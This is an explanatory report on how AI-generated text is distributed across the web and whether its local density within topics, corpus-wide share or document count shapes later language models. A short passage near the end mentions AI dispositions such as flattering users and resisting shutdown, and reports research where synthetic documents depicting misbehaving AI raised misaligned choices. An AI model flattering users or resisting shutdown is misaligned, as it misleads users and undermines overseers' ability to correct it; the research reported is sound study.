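# How AI-generated text concentrates in particular topics, and whether that shapes later language models

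## What counts as AI-generated text and how its share is measured

AI-generated text is text that a language model has produced or substantially rewritten. It was rare on the public web before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it now appears on a sizeable minority of pages. Developers gather much of their training text from the web, so new language models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. Researchers often report the share of AI-generated text as a single percentage for the whole web, but some kinds of website, some languages and some topics contain far more of it than others. How strongly a later model picks up the traits of earlier ones might depend on the overall percentage or on the percentage within a particular topic or kind of text, and the two can differ widely.

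### Language models and their training text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A program feeds the model text from a large collection (a corpus), compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. The procedure treats human-written and machine-written sentences the same way. The resulting base model continues a text in whatever way the corpus makes likely. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using chosen dialogues, people's preferences between answers, or rewards. A successor is any later model whose training text includes the output of earlier models.

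Training corpora typically contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and most developers build them partly from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's public archive of web pages. The archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. It omits pages behind a login, including much of social media. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the archive's monthly snapshots as partial samples of the sites a crawler can reach.

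Much writing on the web mixes human and machine work. Someone drafts a paragraph and asks a chatbot to tidy it, or edits a chatbot's draft. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, count as AI-generated any text that a language model generated or revised, and they score each page as a whole. In practice, how much a model must contribute before a text is counted depends on the detector, the program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. They tested two detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model, which had supplied a median of 77% of the tokens. Open Pangram, a freely available classifier trained on labelled examples, flagged 94% of these texts, while Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to two language models, flagged 34%.

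Machine-translated text is text that a translation system has produced, whether or not that system is a general language model. "Machine text" covers both machine-translated and AI-generated text.

### Share, context and local density

The corpus-wide share is the fraction of a whole body of text that is machine text. A context is a set of documents or prompts that a model can recognise as alike, by topic, language, format or source. Local density is the fraction of the text within one context that is machine text. If one divides a corpus into contexts that do not overlap, and writes *w* for the fraction of the corpus that falls in a context and *d* for its local density, then

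corpus-wide share = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

Visokay and colleagues assemble their own figure for the web in this way, from many small groups of pages. Their breakdown by length of text shows the arithmetic, for pages in August 2026:

| Length of page | Weight (share of pages) | Local density | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | 21.2% | 15.2% | 3.2 points |
| 150–299 words | 25.0% | 16.7% | 4.2 points |
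| 300 words or more | 53.8% | 30.2% | 16.2 points |
| All pages | 100% | | 23.6% |

Readers can infer very little about individual topics from the corpus-wide share. A topic that makes up 1% of a corpus and is 90% machine text adds 0.9 percentage points to that share, so a reader who knows only that the total is 2% can't tell whether such a topic exists. The identity also holds for any division of the corpus into separate parts, whether by length, language, subject or website, so it doesn't show which division matches what a model treats as alike. For example, a page about mortgages on a commercial site could be grouped by its subject, website or length, and each group can have a different share of machine text.

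The weights also depend on whether the unit is a page or a word. Models train on tokens, and long pages supply more of them than short ones. Since long pages are about twice as likely to contain AI-generated text, counting words instead of pages would raise the total above 23.6%. The higher figure would exceed the share of words that AI wrote, because it would count every word on pages that contain some AI-generated text.

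### How detectors err

Web pages rarely state who or what wrote them, so nearly all the figures come from detectors, and detectors err in two directions. Sensitivity is the fraction of AI-generated pages that a detector flags. Specificity is the fraction of human-written pages that it leaves unflagged; the remainder is the false-positive rate. What a researcher sees is a mixture of the two, which depends on the base rate, meaning the true share among the pages under test:

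flagged share = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, close to what Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text. If 100 of 10,000 pages are AI-generated, the detector flags 72 of them and about 446 of the 9,900 human-written pages. The flagged share is then 5.2%, about five times the true share of 1%, and roughly six of every seven flagged pages were written by people. If 2,400 of the 10,000 pages are AI-generated, the detector flags 1,728 of them and 342 human-written pages, so the flagged share is 20.7% when the true share is 24%. A raw count therefore overstates a low share and understates a high one. For this detector, the errors cancel at a true share of about 14%.

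Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the flagged share by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In the first case, 5.175% minus 4.5%, divided by 67.5%, gives 1%. But error rates change with the kind of text. On English-only pages from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 2.2% on .edu sites and 5.2% on .com sites. On pages that combine English with another language, it wrongly flagged 28.5%. The false positives also cluster within particular websites, which Visokay and colleagues interpret as a sign that the detector reacts to page templates more than to prose. Estimates of local density are especially vulnerable to this problem, because a context whose human writing often triggers the detector will seem full of AI-generated text even after a correction based on an average error rate.

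### Two estimates for the whole web

Visokay and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to deal with these errors. They used all 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. From each snapshot they sampled up to 20,000 web domains in six groups, based on how central each domain is in the network of links. They included every domain in the most central group so that sampling would not leave that group out. They then picked pages at random within each domain, which yielded 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains, across all languages. A page qualified only if software could extract at least 500 characters of main text from it, and 58% of archived pages met this requirement. They scored all the pages with Open Pangram and those containing English with Binoculars as well.

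They estimated the false-positive rate from the 30 snapshots from before 2022. Hardly any AI-generated text existed on the web then, so they treated practically every flag as a mistake. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of these early pages, and it flagged two. They estimated sensitivity from collections of text of known origin. They used a statistical model to estimate the error rates and the true shares of AI-generated text jointly for each group, and weighted each group by its number of pages in the crawl.

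In August 2026, an estimated 23.6% of pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Once the web has filled with new models' output, a rise in flags can come from more AI-generated text or from a detector that mislabels more human text, and the flags alone cannot separate the two. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, fifteen versions of their model give estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. In a smaller pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift from crawl to crawl, and the final level ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.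 They acknowledge that the level at the end of the series is conditional on the single shift. They also estimate that Binoculars did little better than chance on web pages in the period before 2022, so the results depend mostly on one detector.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, from August 2026, gives a much lower number. It reports significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in a July 2026 crawl. Pew took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots since January 2021 and ran them through Open Pangram, which scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Pages scoring 0.2 or above counted as showing significant signs of AI authorship.

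Pew and Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and the same detector, a month apart, but Pew arrived at 10% and Visokay and colleagues at 24%. The difference in languages cannot explain the gap. Visokay and colleagues find more AI-generated text on English pages than on others, so including only English pages should have raised Pew's figure.

Page length and how the text was prepared explain much of the difference. Pew gave the detector the whole body text of each page and set no minimum length comparable to the 500 characters. Visokay and colleagues calculate that if they too had kept every English page and skipped extracting the main text, Open Pangram would have flagged 13% to 19%. They say this range brackets Pew's result, but Pew's 10% lies below it.

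The rest of the difference probably comes from how the two teams handled edited text and error. Both meant to include pages that a person wrote and a model edited, but they set the detector's cut-off differently. On pages from before ChatGPT, Open Pangram flagged about 1% in Pew's samples and 4.5% of English-only pages in Visokay and colleagues' samples. This suggests that Pew used a stricter setting, which wrongly flags fewer pages but misses more lightly edited ones. Pew also published the flagged share without correcting for missed pages. With the 72% sensitivity from the example above and a false-positive rate of 1%, Pew's 10% would become about 13%, and more if the stricter setting lowered the sensitivity.

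The 24% figure has the more suitable denominator for the training of later models, because developers discard very short documents before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly published model, lists such documents among the first things its filters remove. Pew's figure better describes what a randomly captured English page contains. By either estimate, the web-wide share is no longer small. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on Open Pangram and would share any systematic blind spot it has.

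### New pages and the existing stock

A snapshot of the web includes pages published before ChatGPT's release, which lower the measured share of AI-generated text. Pew Research Center therefore also looked at pages dated after the release and found signs of AI authorship on 35% of them. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, which leaves at most about 1,500 pages from the July 2026 sample, all from sites that date their pages.

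In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured AI text on newly published websites. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to sample 10,000 addresses from the Internet Archive, a separate public archive, with at most one per website, and used the earliest saved copy of each. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words and ran that paragraph through Pangram v3, a commercial detector related to Open Pangram. In their own tests, Pangram v3 made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words. By mid-2025, it classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

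The two 35% figures, which Pew presents as in line with each other, match partly by chance. Pew's figure covers everything in a July 2026 crawl that dates from the preceding three and a half years, while Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers sites that first appeared around the first half of 2025. Taking one address per website also gives a hairdresser's homepage the same weight as a large newspaper, and AI-generated text is more common on sites at the edge of the web's link network.

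The marketing firm Graphite narrowed its sample further, to English-language articles and listicles. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) averages the results of three companies' detectors over 55,400 articles, so it depends less on Pangram. Primarily AI-generated articles made up 36% of new articles one year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

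That plateau is hard to reconcile with the accelerating growth of the AI-generated share in the whole stock of pages. Let *s* be the share of AI-generated pages in the stock, *f* the share among new pages, and *r* the fraction of the stock that new pages replace each year. The stock's share then changes by about *r* × (*f* − *s*) a year. If *f* stays at 50%, *s* rises towards 50% more and more slowly as the gap shrinks. The near-doubling that Visokay and colleagues report would therefore require faster turnover, people running old pages through a language model, or a continuing rise in the AI-generated share of product pages, business homepages and other pages that Graphite leaves out. The last seems most likely, because articles were an early and obvious use for chatbots and may have levelled off first.

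### From web pages to training tokens

None of these percentages measures the share of AI-generated text in a training corpus, because a corpus usually pools many years of crawls. Its makers also throw out most of the pages and then add text from elsewhere.

Pooling snapshots from many years by itself greatly lowers the share of AI-generated text. *Olmo 3* started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, dating from mid-2013 to late 2024, and more than nine of those eleven and a half years precede ChatGPT. Working back from the growth rates of Visokay and colleagues gives about 16% as the share of English-only pages that contained AI-generated text in January 2025, just after the last snapshot. The average over all 104 snapshots must be far lower. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) similarly assumes that a pool of pages from before 2023 contains little AI-generated content, but predicts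 that the fraction in Common Crawl will keep rising.

Crawled pages are then filtered. The first round of filters for Olmo 3 cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, removing about 85% of what the crawler had saved. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines how filtering affects pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated junk. A reconstruction of the filters used to build FineWeb, a public corpus, kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages. Two crawls used for FineWeb had captured 36 such pages, and a search of the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls found one. These results don't show how many competent AI-written articles survive filtering, because such articles look much more like the text the filters are meant to keep.

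Web pages are only part of a training corpus. According to the breakdown in *SwaFlow* (2026), Common Crawl pages supply 76% of the training tokens in Dolma 3, the mixture used to train Olmo 3, and scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and Wikipedia supply the rest. By the identity above, each source adds its weight times its density to the corpus-wide share, so a density of 5% in the web portion would add 3.8 percentage points.

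The AI-generated share of a corpus like Olmo 3's is therefore probably well under 24%, though this inference rests on dates and proportions, and this report has not confirmed it by counting tokens. It also may not hold for newer corpora. A developer who took web pages mainly from the 2025 and 2026 crawls would start near the current web-wide share, and one who deliberately adds AI-generated text can end up above it.

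## The argument that density within a context decides what is learned

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it can learn one pattern for mortgage guides and another for court judgments. If it does, the influence of AI-generated text on a later model's mortgage guides depends mainly on how much of it is among the mortgage guides in the training data, and little on its share of the whole corpus. This argument rests on the mathematics of the training loss and on studies of how closely trained networks match each group in their data. The researchers cited below each support part of it, but none claims that local density alone determines what a later model learns. Visokay and colleagues, for example, observe that the same overall prevalence can have very different implications depending on where the AI-generated text appears. They also expect earlier models to shape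 the "conventions, style, and norms" of newer ones, but they don't say which measure of density determines how strongly.

### The loss and its minimum

The loss is the number that training reduces. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Divide the corpus into contexts, and let *w*ᵢ be the fraction of the corpus in context *i*. The loss over the whole corpus is then a weighted sum of the losses within each context:

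*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*L*ₙ

Let *p*ᵢ be the actual distribution of text in a context and *q*ᵢ the distribution that the model predicts there. Each context's loss has two parts:

*L*ᵢ = *H*(*p*ᵢ) + *D*(*p*ᵢ ‖ *q*ᵢ)

The entropy *H* measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* measures how far the prediction is from the actual distribution, and is zero only when the two match.

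A learner with ample capacity that can tell the contexts apart can change its prediction in one without disturbing the others. It reaches the lowest total loss by bringing every divergence to zero. The weight *w*ᵢ multiplies the divergence but doesn't move the point at which it vanishes, so a context that fills a ten-thousandth of the corpus has its own optimum, just as one that fills half of it does. If *m*ᵢ is the distribution of machine text in the context, *h*ᵢ that of human text and *d*ᵢ the local density, the optimum is

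*q*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ*m*ᵢ + (1 − *d*ᵢ)*h*ᵢ

The corpus-wide share does not appear in this expression, but it matters for a learner that cannot tell the contexts apart and has to use one distribution for all of them. The best single distribution is the weighted average of every *p*ᵢ. If machine text reads the same in every context, it enters that average in proportion to the corpus-wide share.

### A niche of 500 documents

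In a hypothetical corpus of a million documents of equal length, 20,000 (2%) are machine text. One niche contains 500 documents, and 400 of them are machine text, so its local density is 80%. Those 400 add only 0.04 percentage points to the corpus-wide share. Both in the niche and elsewhere, a stock phrase appears in 50% of machine documents and 5% of human ones.

Within the niche, 205 of the 500 documents contain the phrase (200 machine and 5 human), or 41%. In the whole corpus, 10,000 machine documents and 49,000 human documents contain it, or 5.9%. A successor that matched the phrase's frequency in each context would use it in 41% of new documents on the niche's subject, while one that ignored context would use it in 5.9% of documents on any subject.

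The gap widens once the phrase has appeared in a document. Of the 205 niche documents with the phrase, 200 are machine text, so the best prediction treats the rest of the document as machine text with 98% probability. In the corpus as a whole, the phrase raises that probability from 2% to only 17%.

The niche's weight does not affect the optimum, but it does affect how much the learner gains by reaching it. If we count only whether the phrase appears, predicting 5.9% instead of 41% adds about 0.52 units of loss per niche document, or 0.00026 when averaged over the corpus. A model with limited capacity, or one whose training ends early, may never make such a small improvement.

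### How closely trained networks match each group

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested image classifiers on a problem with the same structure. They labelled 50,000 pictures as animals or objects and deliberately labelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made 3% of all the labels wrong. They trained a network until it reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, and then showed it new pictures. It classified roughly 30% of the new cats as objects, matching the error rate among the training cats, and its classification of other animals was largely unaffected, although the labels did not distinguish cats from other animals.

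A network can match the proportions of each label in a group while mislabelling some of the group's members. Nakkiran and Bansal also examined AlexNet, an older classifier that chose the right category for only 56.5% of pictures in a test with 1,000 categories. It labelled 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, close to the true 22.4%, though it was wrong about whether a dog was a terrier in roughly 9% of cases.

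The cat result disappeared when Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training early, because the network then didn't reproduce the wrong labels even on its training pictures. Pretraining rarely makes a language model fit its corpus exactly, so the analogy is incomplete. But a language model outputs probabilities, so it can express a rate of 41% without memorising any document. Nakkiran and Bansal note that one might expect a large network with unlimited data to learn the right probabilities under this kind of loss, but they distinguish that expectation from the effect they observed.

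A theorem about predictors of yes-or-no outcomes supports part of the expectation. Such a predictor is calibrated on a group if its average prediction there equals the actual frequency of the outcome. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for all but a limited number of network sizes, a network with nearly the lowest loss possible for its size is approximately calibrated on every sufficiently large group that a smaller network can identify. The network doesn't have to be close to the true distribution in other respects.

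The words "sufficiently large" matter a great deal for a small niche, because the theorem bounds a group's error averaged over the whole population. The bound within the group is the population bound divided by the group's weight. The niche of 500 has a weight of 0.0005, so a population bound of 0.01 would allow any error inside it. Keeping the niche's error below 10 percentage points would take a population bound of 0.00005. Błasiok and colleagues add that their result concerns what networks can represent. It doesn't cover the training algorithms developers use or the amount of data those algorithms need.

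Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from language models themselves in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, meaning that when their confidence was 70%, they were right about 70% of the time. The researchers propose that this happens because pretraining leaves no "easy wins", or simple adjustments that would lower the loss. They proved one link in this explanation and have partial support for the others.

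Nakkiran and colleagues must also assume that a particular set of questions resembles a reasonably sized part of the pretraining text before they can extend their explanation from the whole corpus to that set. They averaged over entire datasets, so their results support local matching more strongly for general-knowledge questions than for a niche of 500 documents. They also found that post-training with rewards systematically breaks the calibration, so a base model that matched its niche exactly might no longer do so after it became an assistant.

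How much text a topic needs is clearest in an artificial setting. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, generated documents from *D* equally common topics, each with its own fixed probabilities for a vocabulary of *K* words. With *N* documents of *T* words each, the best possible learner's excess loss is approximately

*D*(*K* − 1) / (2*NT*)

This is half the number of unknown probabilities divided by the number of training tokens. Learning the individual topics therefore takes many more tokens than the number of topics multiplied by the number of words (*D* × *K*). In one set-up, with 512 topics and 32 words, that product is 16,384 tokens, or 32 per topic. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, improved at the predicted rate.

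Before they reached that point, the transformers trained on many topics used a simpler rule that estimated word frequencies from the prompt itself and treated familiar and unfamiliar topics alike. A later model in this phase would pick up machine style from a machine-written prompt, however much of its training text on that subject was machine-written. The formula also implies that accuracy on a topic depends on how many tokens the corpus has about it. A rare topic would presumably reach the threshold later than a common one, but Cagnetta and Christensen kept all topics equally common and did not test this.

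Their transformers moved from the prompt-based rule to the learned topics as the training set grew. Large models seem to behave less regularly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that saved versions of the openly published models Olmo 3 and Apertus switch back and forth between memorised patterns and patterns taken from the prompt. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 generalised consistently better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. How closely a later model follows a niche's own distribution might therefore depend partly on when its training stopped.

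### When contexts share information

Nothing forces a learner to treat a niche as a world of its own. Mortgage guides resemble other financial guides, and what a model learns from one kind helps it predict the other. A simple formula shows the effect of such sharing on the predicted rate:

predicted rate = (*n* × local rate + *k* × corpus rate) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of documents in the niche, and *k* sets how strongly the rest of the corpus affects the prediction. When *n* equals *k*, the two rates count equally. For the niche of 500 documents, *k* = 500 gives about 23%, and *k* = 2,000 gives about 13%. Only the size of the niche varies in the table, with the local density fixed at 80% and the corpus-wide share at 2%.

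| Documents in the niche | Predicted rate, *k* = 500 | Predicted rate, *k* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 7% |
| 500 | 23% | 13% |
| 5,000 | 38% | 31% |

Even at a fixed density, the number of documents and the corpus-wide share now matter. If the share rose from 2% to 24%, the corpus rate for the phrase would increase from 5.9% to 15.8%. The predictions for the niche of 500 would rise to 28% and 21%, although the niche had not changed.

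The formula comes from older and much simpler language models. MacKay and Peto (1995), in *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model*, derived it for a model that predicts each word from its context, which is just the previous word. They describe the constant as the number of observations needed before the data from a given context dominate. Zhai and Lafferty, in *A Study of Smoothing Methods for Language Models*, used the same formula to rank search results, with a single document as the context and the whole collection as the background, and found that the best constant seemed to vary between collections. Neural networks have no setting called *k*, so the formula here illustrates what sharing does, and the values of 500 and 2,000 are not measurements of any real model.

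MacKay and Peto also showed that a word's raw frequency is a poor guide to how likely it is in a new context. They wrote a passage that keeps repeating "you see", in which "you" and "see" each occur 11 times. In most cases "see" comes straight after "you", whereas "you" follows many different words. After a word the model has never encountered, "you" should therefore be more probable than "see". Their model predicts a word in one context partly from how many other contexts it has appeared in. For machine text, this suggests that a stock phrase found on every subject will spread into a niche with little machine text of its own much more easily than a phrase that machine text repeats thousands of times on one subject.

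### Where a context begins and ends

The figure of 41% depends on treating the 500 documents as one context. If all 400 machine documents are guides with headings and bullet points and all 100 human documents are forum posts, a successor that distinguishes the formats would use the phrase in 50% of guides and 5% of forum posts. If the successor instead groups the niche with other personal-finance pages, for a total of 10,000 documents of which 1,000 are machine text, the rate would be 9.5%. Anyone who chose the boundary after seeing the result could make almost any rate between 5% and 50% match some local density, so a fair test has to fix the contexts in advance.

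Nakkiran and Bansal offer a way to do this. They call a division of the data a "distinguishable feature" if a model of the same kind, trained on the same number of examples labelled with that division, learns to sort new examples correctly. The division into cats, dogs and other classes is a distinguishable feature for the network in their main experiment, but not for a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs. The simpler network's errors were not confined to cats. Even a strong network might not learn to split the dogs by age.

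By this criterion, contexts depend on the model as well as the text. A more capable model with more data can distinguish finer groups, so local density measured by broad topic may be accurate for a small later model but not for a large one. The model also needs clues that tell the groups apart when it makes its prediction. If a developer strips web addresses from the corpus, the model can distinguish commercial sites from hobbyists' pages only by their wording and layout.

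A prompt may be too short to show which context it belongs to. In Cagnetta and Christensen's model, the number of words needed to identify a topic grows with the logarithm of the number of topics, so doubling the number of topics adds only a fixed number of words. Their topics are random and therefore very different from one another, whereas neighbouring subjects on the web share most of their vocabulary. While several contexts remain possible, the best prediction is an average of the predictions for each context, weighted by how probable that context is given the prompt so far.

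A model may also tie what it learns to a feature of the text that nobody intended as a cue. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* warns that in fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a narrower dataset, any fixed pattern in the training prompts can become a condition for whatever traits the model learns alongside it. The same might happen in pretraining if, say, most machine-generated documents in a niche shared a standard opening line. A later model could then reproduce their traits after that line but rarely elsewhere in the niche, even if machine-generated text made up 80% of the niche.

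### Style, errors and dispositions

Local density matters only where machine text differs from human text. The optimum can also be written as

predicted rate = human rate + *d* × (machine rate − human rate)

For the stock phrase, this is 5% plus 80% of the 45-point difference. If a trait is equally common in machine and human text, density has no effect on it, even in a niche where people have stopped writing.

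AI-generated text differs measurably from human writing in style. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared nine frontier and near-frontier models with human writers. All nine more often gave inanimate subjects verbs that normally take a living one, and all used more rare word sequences. Most also stacked more nouns together. Much of the difference seems to arise in post-training. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) measured how much of a text matches existing corpora word for word. In all five kinds of text tested, human writing overlapped most, base models' output less, and post-trained models' output least. Most AI-generated text on the web presumably comes from post-trained assistants, so it differs from human text more than a base model's output would.

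*Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), however, compared 13 models on four topics and found notable variation between them. Opening disclaimers and references to being an AI were specific to certain models and concentrated in climate and global warming. If only a quarter of the niche's machine documents came from a model that used the phrase in 50% of its documents, and the others used it at the human rate, the niche's rate would be 14% instead of 41%. Density therefore has to be measured separately for each model's output. Features that most models share, such as stacked nouns, also appear across many subjects, so a successor would learn them from the wider corpus even if it saw little machine text in a given niche.

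Errors about particular facts are more local, because the relevant context can be as narrow as a single question. Density also affects them differently, because users often see only the model's most probable answer. Suppose that 80% of machine documents and 5% of human ones give the same wrong answer to a question, and the rest give the right one. The wrong answer becomes the most common once local density exceeds 60%. A successor that always gives its most probable answer would then go from being right every time to being wrong every time. If different models make different mistakes, each wrong answer is less common, and the right one can remain the most common at a much higher density.

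A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as flattering users or resisting shutdown. A chatbot's article about mortgages may show its style but little about how it behaves when someone tries to shut it down. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that account, the relevant context for a disposition is a kind of character, and text depicting AI assistants would influence it more than text that assistants happened to write.

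Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) make a similar idea precise in *Alignment Pretraining*, defining an "alignment prior" as how likely a base model is to behave in aligned or misaligned ways when a prompt casts it as a given character. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on a corpus to which they added about 1% synthetic documents depicting AI systems. Documents about misbehaving systems raised the rate at which a model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 51%, and documents about well-behaved systems lowered it to 9%. Language models had written both sets, in nearly equal amounts, so the opposite results came from what the documents depicted and not from the density of machine text.

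Tice and colleagues also tested questions for which they had generated no matching documents. On these questions, the documents about good behaviour still lowered misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, whereas those about misbehaviour had no effect. The drop is hard to explain if a model learns how to act in a scenario only from text about that scenario.

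## The rival arguments from corpus-wide share and from document count

The 41% rate for the stock phrase in the 500-document niche assumed a learner with enough capacity for every context. Real models have a fixed number of parameters and a limited training run, and two rival accounts start from those limits. According to one, the influence of machine text depends on its share of the whole corpus, because a model never learns contexts that barely affect its total loss. According to the other, its influence depends on the number of documents that contain a pattern, regardless of the size of the corpus. In the niche example, machine text makes up 2% of the corpus, 80% of the niche and 400 documents, so forecasts based on corpus share, niche share and document count can be quite different.

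### Limited capacity

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, give the most detailed argument that a model can fail to learn a small dataset. They treat a well-trained model as a learner that can store at most *M* bits about its corpus and reaches the lowest total loss possible within that limit. Their corpus combines ordinary web text with a set of separate facts, which makes up a fraction *r* of the whole, called the mixing ratio.

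Storing one more bit about the facts lowers the total loss by *r* × *p*, where *p* is how often each fact comes up within its own dataset. Storing one more bit about web text lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks as capacity grows, because a large learner has already stored the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls as a power of capacity, with exponent *α*, the facts are worth storing only when

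*r* × *p* > (1 − *r*) × *αA* / *M*ᵅ⁺¹

where *A* is a constant. Gu and colleagues compare the problem to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items first. All the facts are equally common, so they are also equally valuable, and the learner goes from storing none of them to storing nearly all of them over a narrow range of *r* or *M*.

To test this, they invented people with five attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote the facts out in varied sentences and mixed these biographies with a corpus of educational web pages. They counted a fact as learned if the model correctly completed a sentence about it, for example by giving the right city for a person's birthplace. Models with 70 million parameters trained for 32 billion tokens per run on a mixture containing 320,000 biographies. Their accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 10% to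 25% of the tokens, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero up to 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

To test whether the smaller ratios only needed more time, Gu and colleagues lengthened the runs at 20% until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times for the 70-million-parameter model and about 200 times for the 410-million-parameter one. Accuracy remained near zero in both. By the same arithmetic, the larger model reached 80% accuracy at a ratio of 40% after about 100 appearances per biography. It learned almost nothing from twice as many appearances at half the ratio, so the number of appearances was not the deciding factor in this experiment. As the ratio *r* fell, the training time that the smaller model needed to reach a given accuracy first grew in proportion to 1/*r*, then exponentially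 or even faster below about 40%.

The threshold falls as models grow. According to the theory, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/*M*ᵅ⁺¹. In runs with 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency, the fitted exponent was 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. At that exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a similar trend in three families of openly available models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. They used monthly views of Wikipedia articles to estimate how often a fact appears in training text, and the popularity needed for reliable answers generally fell as the models grew.

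They could also make a model learn more by giving it fewer biographies. When they discarded half of the 1.28 million biographies but let the rest fill the same fraction of the corpus, accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to near zero. A dataset's share therefore matters only because it affects how often each fact appears in the whole corpus. If machine-written mortgage guides contained thousands of different mistakes, each on one or two pages, a later model would probably learn few of them, even if machine text filled 80% of the niche. If all the guides repeated the same mistake, that mistake would be much more likely to pass the frequency threshold.

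The corpus-wide share also matters more directly when a model has limited capacity. Matching the stock phrase's rate in the niche of 500 documents barely lowers the total loss, so a model that could reduce the loss more by using that capacity elsewhere would fall back on the corpus-wide rate of 5.9%.

But the pattern in the niche takes little capacity to store. A model can learn a higher rate for one phrase with a single adjustment that improves its predictions across all 500 documents, whereas the 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts. At a mixing ratio of 30%, each biography is about a millionth of the training text, while the niche is a two-thousandth of its corpus. The capacity argument is therefore much stronger for scattered facts than for a style that runs through a whole niche. The biographies are also unusually uniform. Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt thresholds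 when real datasets contain knowledge of varying difficulty, though they maintain that a model may still fail to learn a fact that is too rare.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, extend the capacity argument to corpora with many kinds of text. They assume that domains such as code and books share common skills, like basic grammar, and differ in rare, specialised ones. The specialised skills compete for capacity, so giving more weight to one domain can raise the loss in another. For a skill that the model does learn, the remaining error depends on how many times the skill appeared in training. Their formula fitted measured losses more closely than earlier formulas did, and constants fitted on small models predicted good mixtures for larger ones. If their account is right, a skill's share of the corpus affects whether a model learns it at all, and the number of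 times it appears affects how well. Habits common to most machine text, such as stacked nouns, would presumably behave like the common skills, while the peculiarities of machine-written mortgage guides would compete for capacity like the specialised ones.

### Model collapse and the share of human text

Concern about the corpus-wide share of machine text comes in large part from research on model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models learns from text that earlier ones produced. The models first lose rare kinds of text, then eventually converge on a narrow distribution that is little like the original.

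Sampling alone can cause this. A kind of sentence with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 sentences. If it is absent, a model that matched the sample exactly would never produce it, so no later generation could learn it.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and used it to generate a dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the cycle for nine generations. The models' predictions on real articles became clearly worse when none of the original articles were kept, but only slightly worse when every round included a random 10% of them.

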